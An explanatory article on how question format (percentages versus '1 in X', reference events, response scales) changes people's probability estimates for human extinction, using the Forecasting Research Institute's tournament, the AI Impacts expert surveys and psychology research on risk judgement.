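# How the format of a question changes probability estimates for rare catastrophes

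## What does it mean for a risk estimate to depend on the question's format?

A risk estimate is a probability that someone attaches to a harmful event. Statisticians can calculate the chance of death by lightning from records. No such records exist for human extinction, so researchers have to ask people for estimates. The elicitation format is how they ask, including the response scale, any examples they show, and whether they ask for the probability of the event by a given year or the year by which it reaches a given probability.

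The format of a question can greatly change the estimates people give. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a sample of college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, the median answer was 5%. The institute then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. This time the median was 1 in 15 million.

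A gap like that matters to anyone who compares risks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, made this point about cost-benefit analysis in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In a world of eight billion people, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-15-million chance means about 530. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, argue that deciding which risks to work on first, or accepting more of one risk to reduce another, requires numbers. That seems right, but the numbers only help if they are comparable. If one team asks about pandemics in percentages and another asks about asteroids in 1-in-X form, the estimate for asteroids may be lower because of the format alone.

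### The XPT and the ESPAI

Much of the evidence comes from two projects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022, had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-run questions. The other 80 were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risk. Participants forecast alone at first, then argued in teams and revised their numbers. The tournament had 172 questions, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and this public sample gave both the 5% and the 1 in 15 million estimates. In the tournament, where participants answered in percentages, the superforecasters'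 median for extinction by 2100 was 1% and the experts' was 6%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other, despite months of discussion.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys of published AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. It is useful for studying formats because the team often gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen subsets of respondents. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the 2016 wave went to researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences the year before, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the number of researchers as 1,634. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the two later waves.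 In summer 2022, 738 researchers took part, 17% of those contacted. In October 2023, the team widened the pool to six publication venues, and 2,778 researchers took part, or 15%.

Both projects predate a lot of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time they did, in July 2025. AI estimates from 2022 or 2023 are therefore dated, but we can still learn about the questions by comparing two answers that similar people gave at about the same time.

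### Probability as degree of belief

Beard and colleagues set out two accounts of what a probability such as "5%" means. On the frequentist account, it rests on how often something has happened in past observations. That works for lightning and fairly well for asteroid impacts, but there are no past human extinctions to count. On the subjective or Bayesian account, a probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior belief and revises it using Bayes' theorem, which gives how much each piece of evidence should change the belief. In most of science the prior hardly matters, because there is soon enough evidence to outweigh it. Evidence about extinction is sparse, so, as Beard and colleagues note, the prior matters far more than usual. Sparse evidence also gives respondents little reason to stick to one number if something about the question nudges them towards another.

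Two people may reasonably hold different subjective probabilities of extinction, but each person's beliefs should be consistent with one another. The least demanding test of consistency is whether the person gives equivalent answers to equivalent questions. If two questions concern the same event, and the person knows the same things when answering both, the answers should match once they are converted to the same format.

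The usual argument for this requirement uses betting. A person who gives an event a 5% chance should regard $5 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If the same person gives it a 1 in 15 million chance when asked in 1-in-X form, the fair price drops to less than a thousandth of a cent. A trader could buy the ticket from them at the low price, sell it back at $5, and keep the difference whether or not the event happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction, but the inconsistency would be the same.

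When a survey randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question, no individual can contradict themselves by answering both, so the requirement applies to the groups instead. Large random groups should have similar distributions of beliefs, and if their median estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the most likely cause is the question's format.

If a person's estimate changes with the question's format, something is wrong, but it is unclear from the inconsistency alone which answer to discard. One format may be distorting a firm belief, or the person may have only a vague sense of "very unlikely" that they turn into a number on the spot. Grace and colleagues conclude about their own survey that if seemingly unimportant changes to a question greatly change the answers, even the aggregate answer to any one version is probably not an accurate guide. Consistent answers aren't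 necessarily accurate either, since a group could answer 5% in every format and still be badly wrong.

### Percentages, 1-in-X and odds

Checking whether estimates in different formats are consistent requires converting them to the same scale. Dividing 100 by a percentage gives the X in a 1-in-X chance, so 5% becomes 1 in 20. The same division also converts back, since 100 divided by X is the percentage.

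Odds compare the ways an event can fail to happen with the ways it can happen, so a 1-in-20 chance corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 against. In general, a 1-in-X chance is the same as odds of X − 1 to 1 against. Much of the writing on these surveys loosely calls the 1-in-X format "odds". This does no harm for rare events, since the difference between 15,000,000 and 14,999,999 is negligible. It would matter for common events, since a 1-in-2 chance is 50%, while odds of 2 to 1 against are about 33%.

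| Percentage | 1 in X | Odds against | Base-10 logarithm of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | −0.30 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 | 19 to 1 | −1.30 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 99 to 1 | −2.00 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | −3.00 |
| 0.00033% | 1 in 300,000 | 299,999 to 1 | −5.48 |
| 0.0000067% | 1 in 15 million | 14,999,999 to 1 | −7.18 |

The left-hand column suggests a practical problem. To enter 1 in 15 million in a percentage box, a respondent has to type five zeros after the decimal point, which is possible but awkward.

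### Format, information and wording

People often use "framing" for any change in a question that changes the answers. This covers changes to the response format, to the information respondents have, and to the event itself, but the consistency requirement applies differently to each.

Changing the response format doesn't change the event or what the respondent knows about it. The clearest example is replacing a percentage box with a "1 in X" blank and leaving the rest of the page the same. Another is asking for the year by which the probability reaches a given level, instead of the probability by a given year, since both questions are about the same curve of probability over time. A consistent respondent would give matching answers in both formats, so any systematic gap is due to the format alone.

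The institute showed its public sample reference events, which are rare events of known probability. One was death by lightning, with a lifetime probability of 1 in 300,000. These events gave respondents information they may not have known before, so a respondent who lowered their estimate after reading them was not necessarily inconsistent. The lightning figure is not evidence about the fate of humanity, but it may teach people how small a probability can be, in which case the new answer expresses their belief better than the old one did. Or it may act as an anchor, a number that pulls the answer towards it whether or not it is relevant. The shift in the median doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

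Some changes in wording also change the event being estimated. In parts of the ESPAI, AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes extinction and other outcomes. A higher estimate for this broader question is logically expected and should not be treated as a bias. But respondents may not notice a difference between two questions, or may see one where the survey's designers intended none, so it is often unclear which event they had in mind.

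Real surveys mix these effects. The public sample's median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute changed the response format and supplied reference events at the same time. The event stayed the same, so wording does not explain the drop, but we cannot tell from those two medians alone how much came from the new format and how much from the reference events.

### Catastrophe and extinction

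Comparisons also go wrong when people treat different disasters as the same. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, or more than 800 million people at today's population. Extinction meant a human population below 5,000, so a disaster that left a few thousand survivors would still have counted. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, points out that the definition varied even within the project, because a survey after the tournament asked some forecasters about "human extinction" without giving a population figure.

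Estimates for catastrophe are much higher than those for extinction. Superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%, while experts put them at 20% and 6%. A newspaper that compared one group's catastrophe figure with another survey's extinction figure could report a several-fold difference even if the question's format had no effect.

### Medians and orders of magnitude

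A few high answers can pull the mean estimate of a rare event's probability far above the median. Suppose 99 people put a risk at 1 in a million and one puts it at 50%. The mean is about 0.5%, or 5,000 times what nearly everyone believes, while the median stays at 1 in a million. The gap was smaller in the 2023 ESPAI, where Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI.

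Another reason to prefer medians is that averaging can create a difference between formats even when every respondent is consistent. Suppose three people answer 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. As percentages, their answers are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, with a mean of 3.7%. In the 1-in-X format, the mean of X is 370, and 1 in 370 is 0.27%, so the two means differ by a factor of nearly fourteen. The median is the same probability in both formats, 1% or 1 in 100. Medians can also be used when some respondents type 0, which has no 1-in-X equivalent. However, a median doesn't show how widely people disagree, and two groups with the same median may otherwise have very different answers.

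To measure format sensitivity, take the two median answers as probabilities, divide the larger by the smaller, and take the base-10 logarithm:

format sensitivity = log₁₀(larger median / smaller median)

A result of 0 means that the format made no difference, 0.3 means a factor of two, and each whole unit means a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. For the public sample, dividing the median of 5% by the median of 1 in 15 million gives 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000. The logarithm of 750,000 is 5.88, so the two medians differ by nearly six orders of magnitude. Subtracting the logarithms in the table's last column gives the same result.

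Subtracting the percentages would be simpler, but it hides most of the difference between estimates near zero. The median dropped from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 4.99999 percentage points, or a factor of 750,000. If the second median had been 1 in 1,000, the drop would have been almost the same in percentage points, at 4.9, but only a factor of 50.

Whether two groups' estimates seem to converge can depend on how the gap between them is measured. At the start of the XPT, AI experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, while the ratio fell from 12 to about 8, or from 1.1 orders of magnitude to 0.9. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that someone who cares only about ratios would see little convergence.

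Ratios understate changes between high probabilities. A rise from 90% to 99% is a factor of only 1.1, although the chance of avoiding the catastrophe falls tenfold. This doesn't affect the median extinction estimates in the XPT and the ESPAI, which are all 10% or lower.

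## What happened when the public was asked for "1 in X" instead of a percentage?

To compare its experts and superforecasters with ordinary educated people, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They came mostly from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up the tournament's more general questions with the institute. The graduates answered some of the tournament's questions, giving probabilities as percentages. The institute did not collect their reasons.

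The public's median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the tournament had taught the institute anything, since it could have just asked random people on the internet.

The institute then surveyed the same people again. Karger suspected that someone who gives a low number often doesn't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000, and that seeing some known probabilities might help. This time, respondents first saw ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

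| Extinction by 2100 | Percentage format | 1-in-X format with reference events | Ratio | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 5.88 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 5.78 |

The graduates gave much lower estimates for catastrophe as well as extinction. The drop surprised the Forecasting Research Institute. In the comments under the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee wrote that the team had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament, but had not spent much time on this one.

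The group's median went from 5%, which is 15,000 times the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, to 1 in 15 million, which is one-fiftieth of the lightning risk. Even someone who is vague about what "5%" means can have a view on whether extinction this century is more or less likely than being killed by lightning, and the two medians imply opposite answers to that question.

The format changes the ratio between the risks much less than it changes the estimates themselves. The median for AI-caused extinction is two-fifths of the median for extinction from any cause when people answer in percentages, and half when they answer in the 1-in-X format. This may be because people keep one answer in mind while giving another. A respondent who has typed 15 million for extinction from any cause knows that AI alone can't be more likely than that, and so types a larger X. Still, if the pattern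 held up, surveys like this would be better evidence of how people rank risks than of how large they think each risk is.

### Other answers from the same sample

The graduates also predicted the year humanity would go extinct, and Williams reports a median of 2500. This fits the 5% estimate far better than the 1 in 15 million. If the yearly risk stayed constant at the level that gives 5% by 2100, the chance of extinction would reach 50% around the year 3100. At the level that gives 1 in 15 million by 2100, that would take about 800 million years. Someone could consistently give both the 2500 and the 1-in-15-million answers only if they expected the danger to increase enormously after 2100.

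It would be a mistake to conclude that 5% is what the graduates really believed. Williams also reports that their median for the number of people yet to be born was 9 billion. About 130 million people are born each year, so at that rate humanity would reach 9 billion births in about 70 years, and births would have to stop in the early 2090s. That is hard to square with extinction in 2500, let alone with a 95% chance of surviving past 2100. (Medians for different questions can come from different people, so this doesn't prove that any one respondent was inconsistent.)

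One reader of Williams's post suggested that people heard the word "extinction", imagined how it might happen, and gave the year they pictured. If so, 2500 is when they would expect an extinction if there were one, and it is little guide to how likely they thought extinction was. Either way, the sample's answers were already hard to reconcile before anyone mentioned lightning.

### How far individual people moved

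The figure of 750,000 is the ratio between the two medians, and the typical person's answer may have changed by much less. Suppose that 101 people answer both surveys. In the first, 50 of them think extinction is practically impossible and type 0%, while the other 51 type 5%. The median is 5%. In the second, the 50 sceptics have to fill in some X, so they type 15 million or more, and one person who had typed 5% now types 15 million. The median is now 1 in 15 million, although 100 of the 101 people have hardly changed their minds.

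The real answers are unlikely to have been so neatly divided, and Karger describes the public as having changed its beliefs a lot. But a median can jump a long way when opinion is split, and with extinction it may well be, between people who dismiss the idea and people who worry about it. A better measure of how far people moved would start with each respondent:

individual shift = log₁₀(first estimate / second estimate)

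Researchers could then compare the median of these individual shifts with the 5.88 orders of magnitude in the table. Anyone who typed 0% the first time would need separate treatment, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the invented example, only one person has a shift of 5.88, and half the group has a shift of 0.

Even so, the median of the second set of answers was 1 in 15 million, so at least half were that low or lower, which a few outliers could not have produced. Unless many people had entered 0% or something very close to it in the first survey, a large part of the sample must have lowered its estimate by several orders of magnitude.

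### Two changes at once

The new format and the reference events were introduced together, so either or both could have lowered the estimates. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, as he understood the results, giving people a precise set of reference events would cause them to lower their forecasts. Some readers of the institute's announcement instead attributed the drop to asking for odds.

Another problem is that everyone answered in percentages first and in the 1-in-X format later. People who get the same question a second time may suspect that their first answer was wrong, and they could guess from a list with lightning deaths and future presidents on it which way the researchers expect them to move. They may also have thought about the question more. On the other hand, some people could have remembered their percentage and tried to stay near it. The institute could have measured how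 answers change when the question is repeated by including a control group that answered in percentages both times.

Surveying the same people again did rule out the possibility that the drop came from the second group being more optimistic from the start. People leaving between the surveys are also unlikely to explain it. If they did, half of those who stayed must have believed all along that the risk was 1 in 15 million or less, and either typed something like 0.0000067% into the first survey or rounded it to zero.

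To separate the format from the reference events, researchers would need four groups of people, assigned at random and surveyed at the same time. The institute's two medians correspond to two of the four:

| | No rare examples | Rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage format** | 5% | ? |
| **1-in-X format** | ? | 1 in 15 million |

Suppose that the 1-in-X format without examples gave a median of 1 in 20,000. Changing only the format would then have lowered the estimate from 5% by a factor of 1,000. Suppose also that percentages with rare examples gave 1 in 2,000, which is lower than 5% by a factor of 100. If the two effects multiplied, making both changes would lower the estimate by a factor of 100,000, to 1 in 2 million. The median of 1 in 15 million is lower by a further factor of 7.5, so the two changes would interact, meaning that their combined effect would be bigger than their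 separate effects predict.

Other results would be easier to interpret. If percentages with rare examples produced a median near 1 in 15 million and the 1-in-X format alone produced one near 5%, the examples would be responsible for nearly all of the drop. The reverse result would suggest that the format was responsible. If both of the missing medians were near 5%, the drop would require both changes. If both were near 1 in 15 million, either change alone would be enough, so it would make no sense to ask what share of the drop each caused.

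Readers of the announcement proposed something similar but disagreed about the likely result. One expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples. Another thought that a list of very rare events would affect answers more than the switch from percentages, and offered a small bet on it. The second reader suggested comparing two new versions of the survey. One would give rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning. The other would use the 1-in-X format with more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday (1 in 9) or death in a car accident (1 in 100).

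These two versions nearly fill the gaps in the table, but a list of common events is not the same as no list. If rare examples can pull estimates down, common ones such as the dice and the birthdays may pull them up, which might cause a high median in the 1-in-X version. It would be safer to run six groups, testing each format with no examples, with common examples and with rare examples. The percentage box would also have to accept many decimal places, because nobody could answer between 0% and 1% if it only took whole numbers.

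Dividing a sample of 912 evenly among six groups would put 152 people in each. That should be plenty to detect an effect of several orders of magnitude, but perhaps not to measure a small interaction.

### When the rarest examples were removed

The institute then surveyed the public again with a different list of reference events, which left out the rarest. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several respondents simply chose the lowest number they were shown. He gave no figures, so this is evidence that some people answer this way, but not that most do. Those respondents' estimates of the risk of human extinction depended on which events were listed, even though removing the rarest gave them no new information about that risk.

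Karger offered two interpretations and said he wasn't sure which was right. One is that these respondents are badly miscalibrated. They have no stable number in mind, so they take one from the page. In that case, their earlier percentages are no more trustworthy than their later answers, because they presumably chose those the same way, by picking whatever number between 0 and 100 looked suitably small.

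The other interpretation is that respondents have a stable belief that extinction is as unlikely as anything they can think of, and they choose whichever number conveys it. Similarly, a millionaire filling in an income survey would tick the top box whether it was "over $100,000" or "over $200,000", so the recorded answer could change without any change in income. A respondent who picks the lowest option on every list may likewise mean "very low" each time, with no particular probability in mind.

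This second interpretation is plausible for the people Karger described, but it doesn't easily explain the sample as a whole. The median respondent said 5% when asked for a percentage, although someone who thought extinction was as unlikely as anything could easily have typed 0 or 1. Perhaps 5% felt low enough, or perhaps the people who chose the lowest number on the list had also given very low percentages, and the 5% median reflects other people's answers. Copying from the list can't fully explain the earlier survey either. Its median of 1 in 15 million was rarer than the example of a newborn becoming president, so at least half of the respondents entered a larger X than the 10 million shown beside that example.

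Researchers could test the two interpretations by randomly giving respondents lists that end at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 300,000 or 1 in 10 million, and asking everyone to rank extinction against a fixed set of events without using numbers. If people mean "as unlikely as anything", their estimates should change with the lowest probability listed while their rankings stay the same. If they have no settled view, the rankings should shift too. It would also help to let people answer "less likely than everything on this list", so that they don't have to choose a number to express that.

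Which interpretation is correct matters little for a cost-benefit analysis, because someone who means "very low" hasn't given a number that can be multiplied by the lives at stake, even if the question's format doesn't change their belief.

Karger uses Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of how loosely people connect words with numbers. As he paraphrases it, a New York Times podcast host asked Khan how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and she replied that she had to be an optimist and would err on the side of lower risk. When the host asked whether that meant a 0% chance, Khan said it wasn't zero, but maybe 15%. That is more than seven times the public's median of 2% for extinction caused by AI, and five times the experts' 3%. Judging by her number, Khan would seem more worried than most of the experts in the tournament, even though her words sounded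 relaxed.

Khan was speaking off the cuff, and may have been thinking of people who put the risk at 50%, in which case 15% would be optimistic. Her example shows that an intelligent person can describe a risk as low and still give it a number that many others would find alarming. It doesn't show that her answer depended on the format, because nobody asked her for the same estimate as "1 in X". If the survey's respondents also gave high numbers to risks they considered low, some of those whose answers produced the 5% median may have meant only "unlikely".

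### Attempts to repeat the result

As of the interview in September 2024, the institute had not tried the reference events on superforecasters or experts. Karger still thought the public's result was a reason to be cautious about accepting those groups' estimates, since the public had started from roughly the same numbers. He also described a larger experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, on how people forecast events of low and moderate probability. It had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. In the early data, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether that difference would persist.

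Searches up to December 2026 found no published results from Atanasov's experiment, no replication of the public survey, and no study that separates the effect of the 1-in-X format from that of the reference events. So far, the only evidence for the drop of nearly six orders of magnitude comes from one sample, whose members all answered in percentages first.

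## Why do percentages and odds draw out such different numbers?

Psychologists have studied for decades how question formats affect answers, mostly by asking people about violence, illness and death. They found much smaller shifts than those in the public sample, but their work suggests several explanations, some of which could change an estimate much more than others.

### Position on the scale

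People with only a vague sense that extinction is "very unlikely" may pick a point near the bottom of whatever scale they see. If so, their answer depends mainly on which number the researcher put there.

Suppose a respondent marks a line one-twentieth of the way up. If the line runs from 0 to 100%, the mark means 5%. Now suppose the line is a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios, and that it runs from 1 in 100 million to certainty. The scale covers eight orders of magnitude, so the same mark is 0.4 orders of magnitude above the bottom, at about 1 in 40 million. The two answers differ by a factor of 2 million.

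For a mark at a fraction f of the way up, and a logarithmic scale that covers D orders of magnitude below 1, the gap between the two answers is:

format sensitivity = log₁₀(f) + D(1 − f)

With f = 0.05 and D = 8, this comes to −1.3 + 7.6 = 6.3 orders of magnitude. Where the logarithmic scale starts makes a big difference:

| Lowest point on the logarithmic scale | Meaning of a mark one-twentieth of the way up | Orders of magnitude below 5% |
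|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 700 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 3.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 4.5 million | 5.3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 40 million | 6.3 |

The institute's respondents filled in a blank instead of marking a line, so the illustration applies to them only if they treated the blank like a logarithmic scale, which they may have done. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (Winman, Juslin and colleagues, 2014) describes a standard finding that, for whole numbers, the difference between 10 and 20 feels larger than the difference between 1,010 and 1,020. Psychologists often model this by assuming that people have an internal number line on a logarithmic scale. Someone choosing X may therefore think in terms of the number of zeros, and find it as easy to go from a thousand to a million as from ten to ten thousand. A percentage can't grow this way because it has to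 stay between 0 and 100.

*Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (Slovic and Monahan, 1994) provides the best evidence that people choose an answer by its position on the list. In the study, 191 people, mostly students, read 32 short descriptions of psychiatric patients and judged the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. About half chose from a list that went from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others had a list that began with "less than 1 in 1,000", continued through 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and ended with "greater than 40%". The mean estimate was 44% on the first list and 12% on the second. Answers of 10% or less made up 11% of the total on the first list and 68% on the second.

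Respondents also said whether they considered each patient dangerous. The typical respondent started to say yes at a probability of 60% with the first list and 20% with the second, but both options were about 60% of the way up their lists. The two groups also agreed closely on which patients were most likely to be violent, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average estimates. Slovic and Monahan conclude that people treated the options as ranks, from 1 to 11 or from 1 to 13, and that the numbers had meaning only in relation to one another.

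A rough calculation supports this explanation. Moving each answer on the first list to the same position on the second gives a mean of about 13%, close to the second group's actual mean of 12%. Slovic and Monahan also tested 137 forensic clinicians, whose means were 41% on the first list and 19% on the second. The same calculation predicts about 13% for the second list, so the clinicians seem to have relied partly on position and partly on what the numbers meant.

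If people answer by position, the ratio between formats should be largest for the least likely events, because the formula gives larger ratios for marks nearer the bottom of the scale. The clinicians' answers fit this. For the three patients they thought least likely to be violent, the first list produced estimates about five times as high as the second (15% against 3% in one case). For the four they thought most likely to be violent, the ratio was less than two. Extinction is presumably nearer the bottom of most people's scales than any of these patients.

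*Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) found something similar in a large survey that asked older people in England for the percentage chance that they would live to a certain age. Men and older respondents seemed more optimistic than women and younger respondents, but they had been asked about less likely events, whose chances people overstate more. The differences in optimism disappeared once Comerford adjusted for this. The adjusted answers also better predicted who would die, which suggests that the distortion arose when people turned their beliefs into percentages.

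The effect is hard to remove. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, repeated the test with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, this time using summaries of real cases. The gap persisted even when they taught the clinicians about judging probabilities, or asked for frequencies. The effect also extends beyond probabilities. Eiser and Hoepfner (1991), in *Accidents, Disease, and the Greenhouse Effect*, asked 146 members of the public to estimate the number of deaths from each of 20 causes, and those who chose from a lower range of categories gave lower estimates.

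People also sometimes judge a probability by where it falls on the scale. *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information* describes interviews with members of the public who had just seen their own ten-year risk of cancer. One called the risk "quite low" because it was at the very bottom of the scale. When the interviewers asked what would count as a high risk, the answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%, and more than half the participants couldn't clearly explain their choice of number.

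These experiments varied the range of options, and none compared percentages with the 1-in-X format. So if position is the main cause of the drop in the public's estimates, the switch from "%" to "1 in" may have mattered little in itself. In that case, a list of percentages that went down to 0.00001% should lower estimates nearly as much as the 1-in-X format did, and people's decisions should change much less than their numbers. The clinicians called about a third of the patients dangerous whichever list they saw. Similarly, people who say 5% and people who say 1 in 15 million might want a government to spend about the same amount on preventing extinction.

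### Rounding and floors

Respondents may also have a small number in mind but no easy way to report it. If a question accepts only whole-number percentages, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 1 in 15 million can type 0, which means extinction is impossible, or 1, which is 150,000 times their estimate. A slider that moves in steps of one percentage point has the same problem, and some forecasting websites reject any answer below a set minimum.

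People round even when they don't have to. For *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (2013) asked two specialists at the Netherlands Cancer Institute for about a thousand probabilities to use in a computer model of oesophageal cancer. The specialists marked their answers on a vertical scale with both numbers and words, which put "(almost) impossible" at 0, "improbable" at about 15% and "uncertain" at about 25%. Van der Gaag and colleagues acknowledge that this scale "hardly accommodates" probabilities very close to 0 or 1, but the specialists never seemed to want to give such extreme probabilities, and confirmed this when asked. They rounded most of their answers to the nearest 5%.

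The public's median for extinction was 5%, which is the lowest answer above zero for someone who rounds to multiples of 5%. But many of these respondents must have rounded more finely, because their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%.

Rounding alone would also lower the median. If most respondents had believed something like 1 in 15 million and rounded it to the nearest whole percent, the median would have been 0%. To reach 5%, they would have had to avoid 0%, perhaps because it sounds too certain, and also pass over 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%.

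Some groups of people are much more willing than others to answer 0%. Comerford analysed a survey in which over-50s in 14 European countries and Israel estimated their chance of living another 11 to 15 years. The share who answered 0% ranged from 1.6% in Greece to 9.8% in Poland. Comerford argues that differences in optimism don't adequately explain such gaps, so people with the same very low belief may answer 0% in one country and a small percentage in another.

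The response scale matters too. In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned people in a representative Dutch sample to answer questions about their health in one of three ways. Some typed a percentage, some clicked on a line from 0 to 100%, and some clicked on a line that then showed a magnifier. People who used either line were less likely to answer 0% than those who typed, so a typed zero doesn't always mean a firm belief that something is impossible.

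The rounding and position explanations lead to different predictions. If people have a definite small probability in mind and are rounding it, they should report it once they are told they can use as many decimal places as they like in a percentage box, whether or not they see a list of rare events. If they only have a sense of "very unlikely" and choose a position on the scale to match, the extra decimal places should make little difference, because one-twentieth of the way up a scale from 0 to 100 is still 5%.

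### Sampling from memory and imagination

Neither explanation so far covers how people form their beliefs. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases and counting how often the event occurs. In their example, a player at a coconut shy, a fairground game in which people throw balls at coconuts on sticks, can estimate the chance that the next throw will succeed by remembering earlier throws or imagining new ones.

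The raw proportion is a poor guide when there are only a few cases. After picturing one successful throw, the player would conclude that success was certain. The Bayesian sampler therefore combines the count with a prior belief about what probabilities are usually like:

estimate = (S + β) / (N + 2β)

N is the number of cases the person imagines, S is the number in which the event occurs, and β is the strength of the prior. The formula works as if the person had added β extra cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't. When β is 1, the person starts out believing that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible.

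Suppose someone imagines ten futures, and humanity survives to 2100 in all of them. With N = 10, S = 0 and β = 1, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%, which is already higher than the public's median. If humanity dies out in one of the ten, the estimate rises to 2/12, or 16.7%.

A weaker prior gives lower estimates. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater looked at how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "fair chance" appear in a large collection of British texts, and what probabilities people attach to them. The best-fitting value of β was 0.27. Someone with that prior who imagines ten futures without an extinction would say 2.6%, and someone who imagines five would say 4.9%. The second figure is very close to the public's 5%, but this doesn't confirm the theory, because nobody knows how many futures the respondents imagined.

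A rival theory, "probability theory plus noise", also predicts that people will give substantial estimates for events that they think almost never happen. It assumes that people count their cases without any adjustment, but misremember each one with probability d, so that some failures become successes and vice versa. If the underlying belief is P, the average estimate is (1 − 2d)P + d, which is about d when P is almost zero. The two theories give the same average estimates for simple events when d = β/(N + 2β), which is 8.3% for ten futures and a β of 1. Researchers can tell them apart by asking about conditional probabilities.

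Poker probabilities can be calculated exactly, so people's estimates can be checked against them. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked 45 novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how many times in 1,000 deals certain three-card combinations would come up. Participants overestimated the rarest combinations and underestimated the most common ones, as both theories predict. They answered with a count out of 1,000, so the tendency to give estimates too close to the middle isn't limited to percentages.

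Sampling doesn't easily explain the public's drop, because the formula has no term for the response format. Someone who imagines ten futures and answers 8.3% should answer "1 in 12" when asked for 1 in X. To reach 1 in 15 million with a β of 1, they would have to imagine almost 15 million futures without an extinction, and even with a β of 0.27 they would need about 4 million. Respondents who gave such answers must have done something other than count imagined futures, perhaps comparing extinction with being struck by lightning.

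Sampling may still explain why percentage estimates of very rare events start out so high. If it does, getting people to imagine more futures should lower their percentages, though slowly. With a β of 1, going from ten futures to twenty would lower the estimate from 8.3% to 4.5%. The drop might be even smaller if the futures were alike. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) presents a later version of the model, in which each case a person imagines tends to resemble the one before. Ten variations on the same story contain less information than ten independent stories, so someone who allows for this should stay closer to 50%.

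### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

Some answers don't express a probability. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. They attribute the excess to people who say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. It appeared when respondents had to come up with a number themselves and disappeared when they chose from a scale with explicit options.

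Later surveys asked people what they had meant. Comerford describes a survey that asked older Americans for their chance of living to 75. Of those who said 50%, 63% then said they did not think living to 75 and dying before then were equally likely. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and whether each answer was a good estimate or they didn't know. They were more likely to say they didn't know when their answer was 50%.

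Answers of 50% from people who have no idea raise the mean, and a change of format could remove them. Suppose 90 people out of 100 put the chance of extinction at 1%, and the other ten type 50 because they have no idea. The mean is then 5.9%. If the ten had to fill in "1 in X", they might not think of writing "1 in 2", which looks like a much stronger claim than "fifty-fifty". If they wrote "1 in 100" like everyone else, the mean would fall to 1%.

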